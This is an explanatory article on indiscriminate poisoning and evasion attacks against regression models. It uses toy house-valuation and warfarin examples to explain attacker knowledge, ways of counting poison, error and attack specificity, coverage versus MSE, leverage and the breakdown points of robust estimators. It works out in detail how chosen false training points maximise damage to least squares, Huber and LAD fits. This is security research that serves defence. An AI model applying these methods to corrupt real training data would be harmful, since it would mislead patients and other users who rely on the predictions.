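# Indiscriminate poisoning and evasion attacks on regression systems

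## Regression models and the points at which they can be attacked

A regression model predicts a number from facts about a case, such as a drug dose from a patient's age and weight. Attackers can make that prediction wrong in two ways: poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and evasion, which alters the inputs given to the trained model without changing the model. Either attack is indiscriminate if the attacker wants to worsen predictions in general, not just the prediction for one chosen patient.

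People use regression where wrong predictions do real damage, such as in aircraft engine monitoring, drug development, hedge funds and factory quality control (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González et al., *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, 2026). Yet most research on attacks has focused on classifiers, which are models that pick a category, such as "spam" or "not spam". In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger found only one earlier study of poisoning in regression, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea et al., 2018).

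### Fitting a line

House valuation is a familiar regression problem. The property website Zillow publishes price estimates for 116 million US homes, using tax records, feeds from estate agents' listing services and details that owners enter. According to its July 2025 figures, half of its estimates fell within 1.83% of the sale price for homes on the market, and within 7.01% for homes off the market.

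Zillow values houses with a neural network, but a toy model needs only one feature per house. In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) imagine two houses that differ only in location. One is 1 km from the nearest train station and is valued at £500,000, while the other is 4 km away and is valued lower. If each kilometre lowers the value by £20,000, a figure invented here for illustration, the price in thousands of pounds is 520 − 20 × distance in kilometres, and the second house is valued at £440,000.

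That formula is a linear model, and the general form is

f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of features (the input facts), w holds one weight per feature, and w·x means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b is the bias. In the toy case, w is −20 and b is 520. The formula is the same with hundreds of features.

If the second house then sells for £450,000, its residual, the true value minus the predicted one, is +10 (thousand). Training means choosing w and b so that the residuals come out small across all the known sales. The usual yardstick is squared loss, the square of each residual. Squaring makes overestimates and underestimates both count against the model, and it makes one error of 4 weigh as much as sixteen errors of 1. The average over n points is the mean squared error:

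MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the w and b with the lowest MSE on the training data. Take the five points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4). With a single feature, the OLS slope is

w = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, both 2 here. The top and bottom sums are both 10, so w = 1 and b = ȳ − w·x̄ = 0. The line is y = x. It passes through every point, and its MSE is zero. A flat line at y = 2 would have residuals of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and an MSE of 2.

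Real data are noisier, and a model that fits past sales too closely can predict future ones badly. Regularisation counters this by adding to the MSE a penalty on large weights, multiplied by a chosen number λ. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which shrinks them towards zero. LASSO penalises their absolute sizes, which can push some weights to exactly zero and so remove those features. On the five points with λ = 1, ridge gives y = 0.8x + 0.4 (using the common convention of halving the squared weight), and LASSO gives y = 0.75x + 0.5. Both lines miss the clean points slightly because the penalties are designed to shrink the slope. Neither penalty is a security measure, and Jagielski and colleagues found that all the linear models they tried, regularised or not, were vulnerable to poisoning.

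### From data collection to prediction

To value houses, a company first collects records of past sales, each with features (floor area, rooms, distance to the station) and a label, which is the sale price. It then cleans and rescales the records. Jagielski and colleagues did this with a public dataset of 1,460 houses, and turning categories into columns of zeros and ones increased the number of features from 81 to 275. Next, a training algorithm fits w and b to the records, and the company checks the result on sales it held back. When someone enters a new house's details, the model returns an estimated price.

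Poisoning happens at the first step, when an attacker adds false records to the collected sales data. The training algorithm then works as designed, but on bad data. The company's own check may not help much, because if the held-back sales come from the same data, they can contain false records too. Evasion happens at the last step, after the model is finished, when an attacker misstates the details of a house that needs a valuation.

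A poisoner therefore needs access once, before training, and can affect every later prediction from that model, while an evader needs access to each input they want to alter. In the toy model, the owner of the distant house can raise its valuation by £20,000 by claiming to live 3 km from the station instead of 4, without changing anyone else's valuation. Claiming to live next door to the station would raise it by £80,000, but Benfield and colleagues point out that a surveyor would easily spot a lie that big.

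Many companies retrain their models regularly on new data. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this makes poisoning easier, because each update is another chance to insert false records. Their examples include a medical system that adjusts treatment using data crowdsourced from patients' devices, where someone who controls a few devices could submit fake readings.

The same input channel can also serve both attacks. *How Accurate Is My Zestimate, and Can I Influence It?* (Arthur, 2022) explains to Zillow users that an owner can prove ownership of a home and then edit its facts, for example from two full bathrooms to three, and that the new information feeds into the estimate. The feature is meant for honest corrections, but a dishonest edit to such a field is evasion, since it changes the input to a trained model. If a company later used the edited record for training, with the eventual sale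 price as the label, the record would be a poisoned training point.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also lists attackers who control the model's parameters or source code. These attackers can change the model directly, so they don't need false house records.

### What the attacker knows

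In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the final values of w and b. Few real attackers would know all this. The main reason to study the case anyway, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume their attacker knows the training data, the features and the model, but not which defence the victim uses.

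Researchers disagree about how little an attacker must know to count as "black-box". The black-box attacker that Jagielski and colleagues described in 2018 cannot see the training data but knows the features and the learning algorithm, and can collect a substitute dataset. This is enough to train a copy of the model and work out the attack on the copy. Müller and colleagues' attacker has only a smaller substitute dataset and does not know what kind of regression model the victim uses. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, who may be able to query the model, and would call the 2018 attacker "grey-box". A claim that an attack works in the black-box setting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

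Keeping the training data secret protects a model less than one might hope. Jagielski and colleagues used substitute data to design poisoned points, then used those points against models trained on different data. They tried two attacks on two kinds of model across three datasets. In nine of the twelve combinations, the resulting MSE was within 12% of what the same attack achieved with the real training set. Among the exceptions, both on the house data, one substitute attack did less than half the damage of the original and another did 78% more.

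### What the attacker can change

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish between poisoners who can alter only the labels, only the features, or both. Which category applies depends on which parts of the data the attacker supplies. A homeowner may be able to misreport the number of bathrooms but not the sale price in the public register, and so can alter only the features. A dishonest clinic that contributes whole patient records to a shared dataset can alter both.

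Attackers also have to choose plausible values. A room temperature of −400 degrees Celsius will raise suspicion, as Müller and colleagues note, and so will an absurd drug dose. Researchers usually model this constraint by letting the attacker pick any value between a fixed minimum and maximum, typically those of the clean data.

Attacks also differ in how many points they poison. One realistic figure comes from a dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. According to Müller and colleagues, 59 contributors assembled the dataset, so the average contributor supplied about 1.7% of the data. A single malicious contributor could poison roughly that much without hacking anything.

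Researchers disagree about the largest share of the training set an attacker could realistically poison. Jagielski and colleagues stop at 20%, arguing that attackers in settings like crowdsourcing control only a small share of participants, and that learning an accurate model from more heavily poisoned data may be infeasible anyway. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) also treats 20% as a worst case. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that much training data now comes from sensors and other connected equipment. Organisations tend to buy these devices from a few suppliers, so many units share the same flaws, and an attacker who can break into one can break into the rest with little extra effort. The 20% ceiling looks reasonable for a dataset with dozens of independent contributors, but too optimistic for a factory full of identical sensors.

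### Two ways of counting poison

A figure like "20% poisoning" is ambiguous because some papers report the poisoning fraction, which is the poisoned share of the whole training set, and others report the poison-to-clean ratio. With n clean points and p poisoned ones, the fraction is p/(n + p) and the ratio is p/n. For example, 20 poisoned points added to 100 clean ones give a fraction of 16.7% and a ratio of 20%.

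| Poisoned points added to 100 clean ones | Poison-to-clean ratio | Poisoning fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 25 | 25% | 20% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% |

A ratio α corresponds to a fraction α/(1 + α). Jagielski and colleagues define both quantities but misprint the fraction as n/N, where N is the total; only p/N matches the rest of their formula.

Poison can be measured as a fraction of the combined dataset or as a ratio to the clean data. The choice hardly matters for small amounts of poison, but it does for larger amounts, and the two measures are easy to mix up. Müller and colleagues describe a filter that discards suspicious training points, and call its setting ε the estimated fraction of poison. But the filter keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the combined dataset, which is correct only if ε is the ratio. If ε is set to the true fraction of 16.7% for the 120 points above,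 the filter keeps about 103 of them, although only 100 are clean.

### Why regression is not classification with more classes

Treating regression as classification with a very large number of categories, and applying results on classifiers to it unchanged, leads to several errors.

A classifier's output changes only when an input crosses a decision boundary, the line between two categories. If a classifier sorts inputs into "above 2.5" and "below 2.5", moving an input from 1 to 2.4 does not change the output. Regression has no such boundary. With the fitted line y = x, the same change in input raises the prediction by 1.4. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) write in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks", and their attacker makes the change in output as large as possible.

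This also complicates defense. An ideal classifier gives the same answer when its input changes slightly, so a defender can aim for that. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) argues that this aim does not carry over to regression, where some change in the output is expected. A property valuation model, for example, should respond to small differences in floor area. The defender therefore has to decide how much change is too much, which cannot be determined by mathematics alone.

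Errors in regression also have a size and a sign. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025) contrasts an attacker on a classifier, who accepts any wrong class, with an attacker on a regression model, who wants the prediction as far above or below the truth as possible. An error of one pound in a predicted house price would be of little use to an attacker. The sign can matter as much as the size. For example, too much warfarin causes bleeding, while too little allows clots.

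The last difference gives poisoners more choice. A point in a two-class dataset has only one wrong label, but in regression they can choose any number in the plausible range. Earlier attacks on classifiers fixed the false label before searching for harmful features. Jagielski and colleagues used the extra freedom to adjust the label and the features together. Someone adding a sixth point at x = 4 to the five clean ones could label it 0, which is as far from the line as the range of the data allows and easy to notice. They could also label it 3.5, which does less harm but could pass for ordinary noise, and then add several more like it.

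## What it means for an attack on numerical predictions to be indiscriminate

An attacker who wants to worsen a model's predictions in general might accept any errors or want a particular kind, such as overestimates. "In general" could mean that the average error rises, that most users get a bad prediction, or that every user does. One false training point can achieve one of these outcomes without achieving another.

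### The two axes of an attacker's goal

Attack specificity is about whose predictions the attacker wants to spoil, and runs from targeted to indiscriminate. Error specificity is about what sort of wrong answer they want. An error-generic attacker accepts any wrong value, while an error-specific attacker is after a certain kind. The two axes combine freely, as these examples from house valuation show:

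| | Error-generic | Error-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | A competitor wants a valuation website to look unreliable, and doesn't care whether its prices come out high or low | A group of investors wants every house in a city undervalued, so that they can buy cheaply |
| Targeted | A seller wants a bad estimate for a rival's house. Too high would put buyers off, and too low would cost the rival money | A homeowner wants their own house valued £80,000 higher, with no change to anyone else's |

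In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) introduced error specificity for classifiers with more than two classes. They thought error-specific attacks were plausible only in these multiclass problems. A spam filter can misclassify a spam message in only one way, but a classifier of handwritten digits can mistake a 3 for any of nine other digits. The idea fits regression even better, since every number except the true one is a wrong answer. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues apply both axes to regression.

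Muñoz-González and colleagues warn in a footnote that other researchers use "targeted" for attacks that seek a specific error, and Biggio and Roli (2017) repeat the warning in *Wild Patterns*. Under that usage, the investors in the table would be running a targeted attack, even though they want to affect every house in the city.

Both axes translate into mathematics fairly directly. Let T be the set of inputs that the attacker cares about, and let f(xᵢ) be the attacked model's prediction for input i, whose true value is yᵢ. An error-generic attacker tries to make this as large as possible:

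(1/|T|) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

where |T| is the number of inputs in T. This is just the MSE on T. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues switch between the two kinds of attack specificity by changing T: a representative sample of clean data makes the attack indiscriminate, and a chosen subset makes it targeted. For error-specific attacks, Muñoz-González and colleagues replace the true labels with the ones that the attacker wants, tᵢ, and make the error on those as small as possible:

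(1/|T|) Σ (tᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Investors who want a 10% undervaluation would set tᵢ = 0.9yᵢ for every house. The homeowner would add £80,000 to the true value of their own house and keep tᵢ = yᵢ for all the others. (With poisoning, the attacker controls f only through the training data, which makes this a bilevel problem.)

Keeping the true labels for the other houses matters. Jagielski and colleagues describe a targeted poisoner as someone who causes specific mispredictions while preserving the other predictions, but they suggest that such an attacker can measure success on the points of interest alone. That measure ignores errors in the other predictions, so an attack with a targeted aim could easily have an indiscriminate effect. In a linear model with one feature, some effect on other predictions is close to unavoidable, because any change to the line that moves the prediction at x = 4 also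 moves the prediction at every other input, with at most one exception.

### How "availability" came to mean "indiscriminate"

Many papers call indiscriminate poisoning an "availability attack". The term comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, whose running example was an intrusion detector, a program that labels network traffic as normal or hostile. They sorted attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates attackers who alter the training process from those who only probe or exploit the finished model. The second, specificity, is a continuous spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate. The third, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get hostile traffic labelled as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors on both normal and hostile traffic that the system becomes "effectively unusable".

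In this original scheme, availability and indiscriminateness were separate properties. Barreno and colleagues list both a targeted availability attack, which makes the system unusable for one person or service, and an indiscriminate integrity attack, which lets in at least one intrusion, no matter which.

The term "availability" made sense for intrusion detectors. When a detector misclassifies legitimate traffic as an attack, it blocks that traffic, and a user loses access to a service. If there are enough false alarms, the administrators may have to switch the detector off.

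For over a decade, researchers treated availability and indiscriminateness as separate properties of an attack. Biggio and Roli classified attacks by each property separately, and added privacy violations as another kind of harm. Muñoz-González and colleagues stated explicitly that an availability attack could be targeted or indiscriminate. But when Jagielski and colleagues extended poisoning to linear regression in 2018, they defined an availability attack as one that affects predictions indiscriminately, and equated this with a denial of service. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also link availability with indiscriminateness.

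In the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy, NIST defined an availability attack as "an indiscriminate attack against ML" that tries to break down the model's performance. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues dropped "indiscriminate" from the general definition. They define an availability breakdown as disrupting other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system's services, and an integrity violation as forcing the system to misperform and produce predictions that suit the attacker.

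They still use the older meaning in their chapter on poisoning, where they write that availability poisoning typically degrades the model indiscriminately "on all samples". Their classification of poisoning draws on *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), which divides poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a pattern that the attacker planted during training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, however, lists availability separately from attack specificity.

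For regression, "availability" is a misleading name. A poisoned valuation model answers every request as quickly as before, but its answers are inaccurate. The 2025 definition better fits energy-latency attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues also classify as availability attacks. In these, an attacker's queries slow the model down and waste electricity. In slides on the same classification, Vassilev describes integrity violations as causing "incorrect model output", which is what poisoning a regression model does.

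NIST's taxonomy can also put attacks that cause identical harm in different categories. In the toy model from the previous section, price = 520 − 20 × distance, with price in thousands of pounds and distance in km. A poisoner who lowers the constant to 500 takes £20,000 off every valuation. Someone who tampers with the incoming data so that every distance reads 1 km too long produces the same valuations. The taxonomy classes the poisoning as an availability attack but the tampering as an integrity attack, because it treats all evasion as an integrity violation.

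In papers on regression, it seems safest to read "availability attack" as just a conventional name for indiscriminate poisoning. The original idea, in 2006, was that people will stop using a model that is wrong often enough, and one could still defend the name on that basis. But the attack may do the most damage when people keep using the model, because a wrong drug dose looks like any other dose and is harder to notice than an outage.

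### Three readings of "every input yields an inaccurate output"

"Degradation on all samples" sounds like the strong claim that every input yields an inaccurate output. We can make this precise in at least three ways, each of which compares the attacked model's predictions on m test inputs with the known true values.

The loosest reading is that predictions are worse on average:

MSE = (1/m) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

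Jagielski and colleagues score an attack by the difference between the poisoned model's MSE and the clean model's on the same test data.

Another reading counts the bad predictions. This requires a tolerance τ, the largest error that the user can accept. Coverage is then the share of inputs whose error exceeds it:

C(τ) = (number of inputs with |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| > τ) / m

The literal reading allows no exceptions, so what matters is the smallest error on any input:

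Eₘᵢₙ = minimum over i of |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

If Eₘᵢₙ is above the tolerance, every output is unacceptable and coverage is 100%. The reverse also holds, so the literal reading of "indiscriminate" is equivalent to full coverage. When an attack falls short of full coverage, coverage is more informative than Eₘᵢₙ, because a single accurate prediction is enough to bring Eₘᵢₙ down to zero.

Each input that counts towards coverage adds more than τ² to the sum of squared errors, so coverage can't exceed MSE/τ². A low MSE therefore limits how many predictions can be badly wrong, but a high MSE doesn't guarantee that many are, because a few very large errors can also produce one.

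### Two false points compared

The five points on the line y = x show the conflict. Suppose an attacker can add one false point with a label of 0, at either x = 4 or x = 2.

Adding the false point (4,0) changes the slope to w = 0.5 and the line to 0.5 + 0.5x, which lowers the right end and raises the left. Adding (2,0) instead leaves the slope unchanged because the false point is exactly at the average x. It lowers the average label from 2 to 5/3, so the whole line drops by 1/3 to x − 1/3.

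Measured on the five clean points, the two attacks look like this:

| | Adding (4,0) | Adding (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 0.5 + 0.5x | x − 1/3 |
| Size of error at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.33 at every point |
| MSE | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Coverage at a tolerance of 0.3 | 80% | 100% |
| Coverage at a tolerance of 0.4 | 80% | 0% |
| Smallest error | 0 | 0.33 |

Measured by MSE, the point (4,0) is nearly seven times as damaging as (2,0). But it fails the literal test, because the user at x = 1 still gets a perfect prediction. The point (2,0) passes that test at a tolerance of 0.3.

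Coverage can depend heavily on the tolerance, so a coverage figure reported without the tolerance is not very informative. If the user can accept an error of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the uniform attack goes from spoiling every prediction to spoiling none, while the coverage of (4,0) stays at 80%. An attacker who spreads the damage evenly without knowing the tolerance therefore risks spoiling no predictions at all.

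Coverage also depends on which inputs people enter. After the (4,0) attack, the error at any x is 0.5 × |x − 1|, which is at most 0.3 for inputs between 0.4 and 1.6. If users' inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 4, coverage would be 70%, slightly below the 80% in the table. If all their inputs fell between 0.4 and 1.6, coverage would be zero, and the attack would have done them no unacceptable harm.

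The errors also differ in direction. The (4,0) attack produces an overestimate at x = 0 and underestimates from x = 2 upwards, so it would suit the error-generic competitor. The investors who want everything undervalued would prefer (2,0), even though its MSE is lower.

### Why a tilted line is still right somewhere

The lucky user at x = 1 is not a quirk of these numbers. Suppose that the clean model is w·x + b and the poisoned one is w′·x + b′. The difference between their predictions is

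(w′ − w)·x + (b′ − b)

The difference between the original and poisoned models' predictions is a linear function of x, so if any weight has changed, the difference equals zero somewhere. With one feature, the two lines cross at a single point, x = (b − b′)/(w′ − w), which for the (4,0) attack is (0 − 0.5)/(0.5 − 1) = 1. With two features, the models agree along a line of inputs, and with more features, they agree on a plane or hyperplane. An attack can move every prediction only by changing the intercept b and leaving all the weights unchanged, as (2,0) does.

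So an attack that changes the weights of a linear model can't alter its output for every conceivable input. In practice, though, the lines may cross outside the range of real inputs. Adding (2.5,0) to the five points gives a line of roughly 0.90x − 0.20, which crosses y = x at x = −2. If all real inputs lie between 0 and 4, every prediction is too low, by between 0.20 and 0.61. The MSE is 0.19, higher than for (2,0), although coverage at a tolerance of 0.3 falls to 80% because the error at x = 0 is only 0.20. The argument also applies only to linear models, since the predictions of two neural networks can differ at every input by an amount that varies.

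Evasion doesn't have this problem. If an attacker adds the same change δ to the features of every input, a linear model's predictions all shift by the same amount, w·δ. In the running example, subtracting 1/3 from every x changes the predictions to x − 1/3, the same predictions that poisoning with (2,0) produces. However, it is difficult for the attacker to gain access to every input.

### When an attack corrects a prediction

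So far we have assumed that the clean model is perfect, so any change to a prediction makes it worse. Real models make errors even before an attack, and an attack can accidentally correct some of them.

A hypothetical sixth case, which was not in the training data, has x = 3 and a true value of 2.6. The clean model predicts 3, which is 0.4 too high and outside a tolerance of 0.3. After the (2,0) attack, the prediction falls to about 2.67, which is only 0.07 too high and within the tolerance. The attack moves this prediction by exactly as much as all the others, but makes it more accurate for this user.

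Lowering every prediction by s reduces the error wherever the clean model overestimated by more than s/2. OLS residuals average zero on the training data, so noisy data will always contain some overestimates, and a small downward shift will usually improve some predictions. But because the residuals cancel out, a uniform shift of s raises the MSE on the clean training points by exactly s², however many predictions improve.

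If the clean model's largest overestimate is E, the attacker can be sure of pushing every error past the tolerance τ only when the shift s is greater than E + τ, which is 0.7 in this example. One false point at (2,0) gives a shift of 0.33, two give 0.57, and three give 0.75. A single user whose prediction was already too high therefore raises the number of false points needed to harm everyone from one to three, a poisoning fraction of 37.5%.

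One way around the problem is to compare attacked predictions with the clean model's predictions instead of with the true values. By that measure, the attacker succeeds in the sixth case, as in all the others. Jagielski and colleagues do something similar in their warfarin case study, where they report how much poisoning changed patients' doses. This comparison measures the attacker's influence reasonably well, but it doesn't show that an output is inaccurate, since some of the changed doses could have moved closer to the right one.

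### What researchers optimise

The literature on attacks mostly uses MSE. Vassilev and colleagues define the attacker's objective in regression as maximising it, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that most existing poisoning attacks on regression do this, as does their own. MSE is a practical choice because it is usually what the model was trained to minimise, it doesn't require a tolerance, and it changes smoothly as the attacker adjusts a false point. Coverage changes in jumps, so it is awkward to use with the gradient methods that these attacks rely on.

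Research on guarantees has instead focused on individual predictions. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2022), the defender sets a lower and an upper bound for each prediction, and the method certifies how much poisoning the prediction can withstand before it could leave that range. If five false points might push the prediction above the upper bound but three might push it below the lower bound, the guarantee covers up to two. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that the same approach extends to attackers who alter features.

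This is essentially the coverage reading from the defender's side. Across regression and classification datasets, Hammoudeh could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions with 1% of the training set corrupted, and up to 30% with 4% corrupted. These figures are best cases, and they don't measure how wrong the remaining predictions might be, which MSE would help show.

MSE alone doesn't show how errors are distributed across predictions. An MSE of 0.75 on five test inputs could come from one error of 1.94 and four perfect predictions, or from five errors of 0.87. At a tolerance of 0.3, coverage would be 20% in the first case and 100% in the second. Squaring also discards the signs, so MSE can't distinguish a model that overprices everything from one that is wrong in both directions. And an attacker who maximises MSE has no particular reason to reach every user, since increasing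 a large error raises MSE more than shifting an accurate prediction by the same amount.

The warfarin study shows how uneven the damage can be. Jagielski and colleagues report that their optimised attack changed the doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%, and those of a tenth of these patients by 358.89%. These figures matter for patient safety, and they cannot be worked out from the MSE.

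## How far a few false data points can move a regression model

In ordinary least squares, a single false point can move the model arbitrarily far. The point moves the fitted line in proportion to its residual, so a label that is a hundred times further off moves the line a hundred times as far. Real attackers rarely have that much freedom, and limits on what they can submit provide most of a regression model's protection.

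### The effect of one added point

Let X be the table of clean inputs, with one row per point and a first column of ones, so that the constant b counts as one more weight. Let β be the full list of coefficients, (b, w), and let y be the list of labels. The OLS coefficients solve

XᵀXβ = Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. An attacker now adds a point with inputs x₀ (again starting with a 1) and label y₀, and the coefficients change by some amount d:

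(XᵀX + x₀x₀ᵀ)(β + d) = Xᵀy + x₀y₀

Subtracting the terms that the first equation already balances leaves

(XᵀX + x₀x₀ᵀ)d = x₀r₀

where r₀ = y₀ − x₀ᵀβ is the false point's residual under the clean model. The solution is

d = (XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ · r₀ / (1 + h₀), with h₀ = x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀

We can check this by multiplying (XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ by the bracket on the left. This gives x₀ + x₀h₀ = (1 + h₀)x₀, and the factor 1 + h₀ cancels.

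The number h₀ is the false point's leverage, which depends only on its inputs. With one feature, it equals 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², so it grows with the square of the distance from the average input. Retraining moves the line h₀/(1 + h₀) of the way towards the false point.

For the five points on y = x, a false point at (4, y) has h₀ = 1/5 + 4/10 = 0.6 and r₀ = y − 4. The formula lowers b by (y − 4)/8 and raises w by the same amount, so the prediction at x moves by

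(y − 4)(x − 1)/8

Setting y = 0 gives the tilted line from the previous section. Setting y = 400 raises the prediction at x = 4 from 4 to 152.5, and a larger y would raise it further.

The same algebra gives the damage in MSE. On the n clean training points, one false point raises it by exactly

r₀²h₀ / (n(1 + h₀)²)

which is 0.75 for (4,0) and about 7,351 for (4,400).

### Leverage and hidden outliers

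*Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) notes that observations far from the bulk of the inputs strongly influence the coefficients, while observations near the centre hardly affect the shape of the relationship, even if their residuals are large. An attacker may not care about the shape, though, since a central point such as (2,0) still shifts every prediction.

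High leverage alone does no harm. Adding (12,12) to the five points doesn't change the fitted line, because the point lies on it. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) calls this a good leverage point, and calls a leverage point bad if it departs from the pattern of the majority. Bad leverage points pull the fitted line towards them, so they often don't stand out once the line is fitted.

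A false point can have a smaller residual than some of the clean points. Adding (12, 0) changes the fitted line to roughly 1.93 − 0.07x, which misses the false point by only 1.07 but misses the clean points at x = 0, 3 and 4 by 1.93, 1.29 and 2.36. A defender who deleted the point with the largest residual would delete the clean point at x = 4.

### Breakdown points

Statisticians measure this kind of fragility with the breakdown point. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace it to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the simpler version for finite samples to Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983). Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, applies the finite version to regression. Take n data points and replace any m of them with arbitrary values. The breakdown point is the smallest m/n at which the estimate can move without limit. (Poisoners usually add points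 instead of replacing them, which changes the exact counts a little.)

OLS breaks down at 1/n, since one point is enough. As n grows this tends to 0%.

Least absolute deviation (LAD) regression minimises the sum of the absolute residuals instead of their squares. Its breakdown point is also 1/n, even though it generalises the median, which has a breakdown point of 50% for a list of numbers. Huber regression, which treats small residuals like least squares and large ones like LAD, also has a breakdown point that tends to 0% as n grows.

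Least trimmed squares (LTS) does much better. It fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared errors over a fixed number of best-fitting points, typically just over half, and ignores the rest. According to *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022), its breakdown point can reach (⌊(n − p)/2⌋ + 1)/n, where p is the number of coefficients and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is about 50% for large n. No method of this kind can do better, because once the bad points outnumber the good ones, there is no way to tell which group is which.

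With the five clean points, LTS returns y = x wherever the attacker places up to three false points. With four false points, the attacker can line them up with one of the clean points, so that a second line also fits five of the nine points perfectly.

A high breakdown point is a fairly weak guarantee because it only means the estimate stays finite, and a finite estimate can still be useless. Rousseeuw concedes that the measure is crude and treats a good breakdown point as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

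### Why Huber regression fails

Huber's loss for a residual r is r²/2 when |r| is at most some threshold k, and k|r| − k²/2 beyond that. The fitted line has to satisfy two balance conditions:

Σψ(rᵢ) = 0 and Σxᵢψ(rᵢ) = 0

where ψ(r) is the residual clipped to the range from −k to k. The first condition balances the upward and downward pushes on the line. The second balances the turning forces, and each push counts in proportion to x. Clipping limits the push from any one point, but not the distance at which the push acts.

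With k = 1, adding the false point (4, 400) to the five clean points gives the fitted line 1.2x − 0.2. The false point's influence on the fit is clipped from hundreds to 1, and the largest error on a clean input is 0.6. Any label above 5.6 gives the same line, so the attacker gains nothing by raising the label further.

If the false point is at x = 12, it is 10 away from the centre, x = 2, so a full push from it would exert a turning force of 10 around the centre. The clean points are at distances 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so together they can exert a turning force of at most 6. The conditions can therefore hold only if the false point's push is 0.6 or less, which means the line must pass within 0.6 of the false point, even if the attacker raises its label to a million.

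On these data the changeover comes at a distance of 6, so one false point can break Huber regression or LAD only if its x is above 8 or below −4. The table gives the MSE on the clean points after adding one false point with a label of 400.

| Method | Breakdown point, large n | MSE after (4,400) | MSE after (12,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0% | 7,351 | 2,448 |
| Huber, k = 1 | 0% | 0.12 | 2,993 |
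| Least absolute deviation | 0% | 0 | 3,011 |
| Least trimmed squares | about 50% | 0 | 0 |

Least squares does better in the last column because a line needs less tilt to reach the same height further away. More surprisingly, Huber and LAD do worse than least squares there, because they also limit the influence of the clean points, which then do less to keep the line in place.

Rousseeuw's own simulation shows the same pattern with much more poisoned data. He generated 30 good points around the line y = x + 2, with inputs between 1 and 4, and added a cluster of 20 bad points centred on (7,2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47 instead of 1, and Huber's method gave almost the same line. Rousseeuw's least median of squares method, a relative of LTS that minimises the median squared residual, gave a slope of 0.97.

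Removing outlying inputs before fitting should help if leverage is the problem. In a simulation with 200 points and 40 features, *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) corrupted the labels of 20 points and the inputs of 10 of those 20. Filtering the inputs first significantly improved Huber regression and also improved LTS.

### What limits the damage in practice

An attacker can increase the error without limit only if the poisoned values are also unlimited. If inputs and labels must stay within the clean data's range of 0 to 4, the worst single point for least squares is a corner, such as (4,0), and it can raise the MSE by at most 0.75.

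The factor h₀/(1 + h₀)² is never more than 1/4, so a false point whose residual is at most R in size can raise the clean MSE by at most R²/(4n). Bounding R requires limits on both the labels and the inputs, because the clean model's prediction can be enormous at an extreme input.

Bounded inputs help Huber regression and LAD even more. With inputs between 0 and 4, the attacker needs three false points, a poisoning fraction of 37.5%, to move their fits without limit. Their breakdown point of 0% therefore poorly describes their behavior in a system that checks its inputs. Two false points can still do finite damage to a Huber fit.

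*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (2020) limits the attacker to an "energy budget" and derives the best single false point within it. In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), the attacker can't choose labels, because the model predicts a key's position in a sorted list and the keys determine that position. Even so, in a relaxed version of the problem, adding another false point at some existing key always increases the loss, so the attacker should add as many false points as the budget allows.

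A false point does less damage when there is more clean data. With 100 copies of each of the five points, the leverage of a point at x = 4 falls from 0.6 to 0.006, and adding (4,0) raises the MSE by about 0.0002 instead of 0.75. Adding 100 copies of (4,0) to the 500 clean points brings the increase back to exactly 0.75. So for bounded values, the poisoning fraction matters more than the number of false points. If copies of (4,0) make up 20% of the training set, the MSE is 0.98. However many copies are added, the line can't move past (4,0), which limits the MSE to 5.33.

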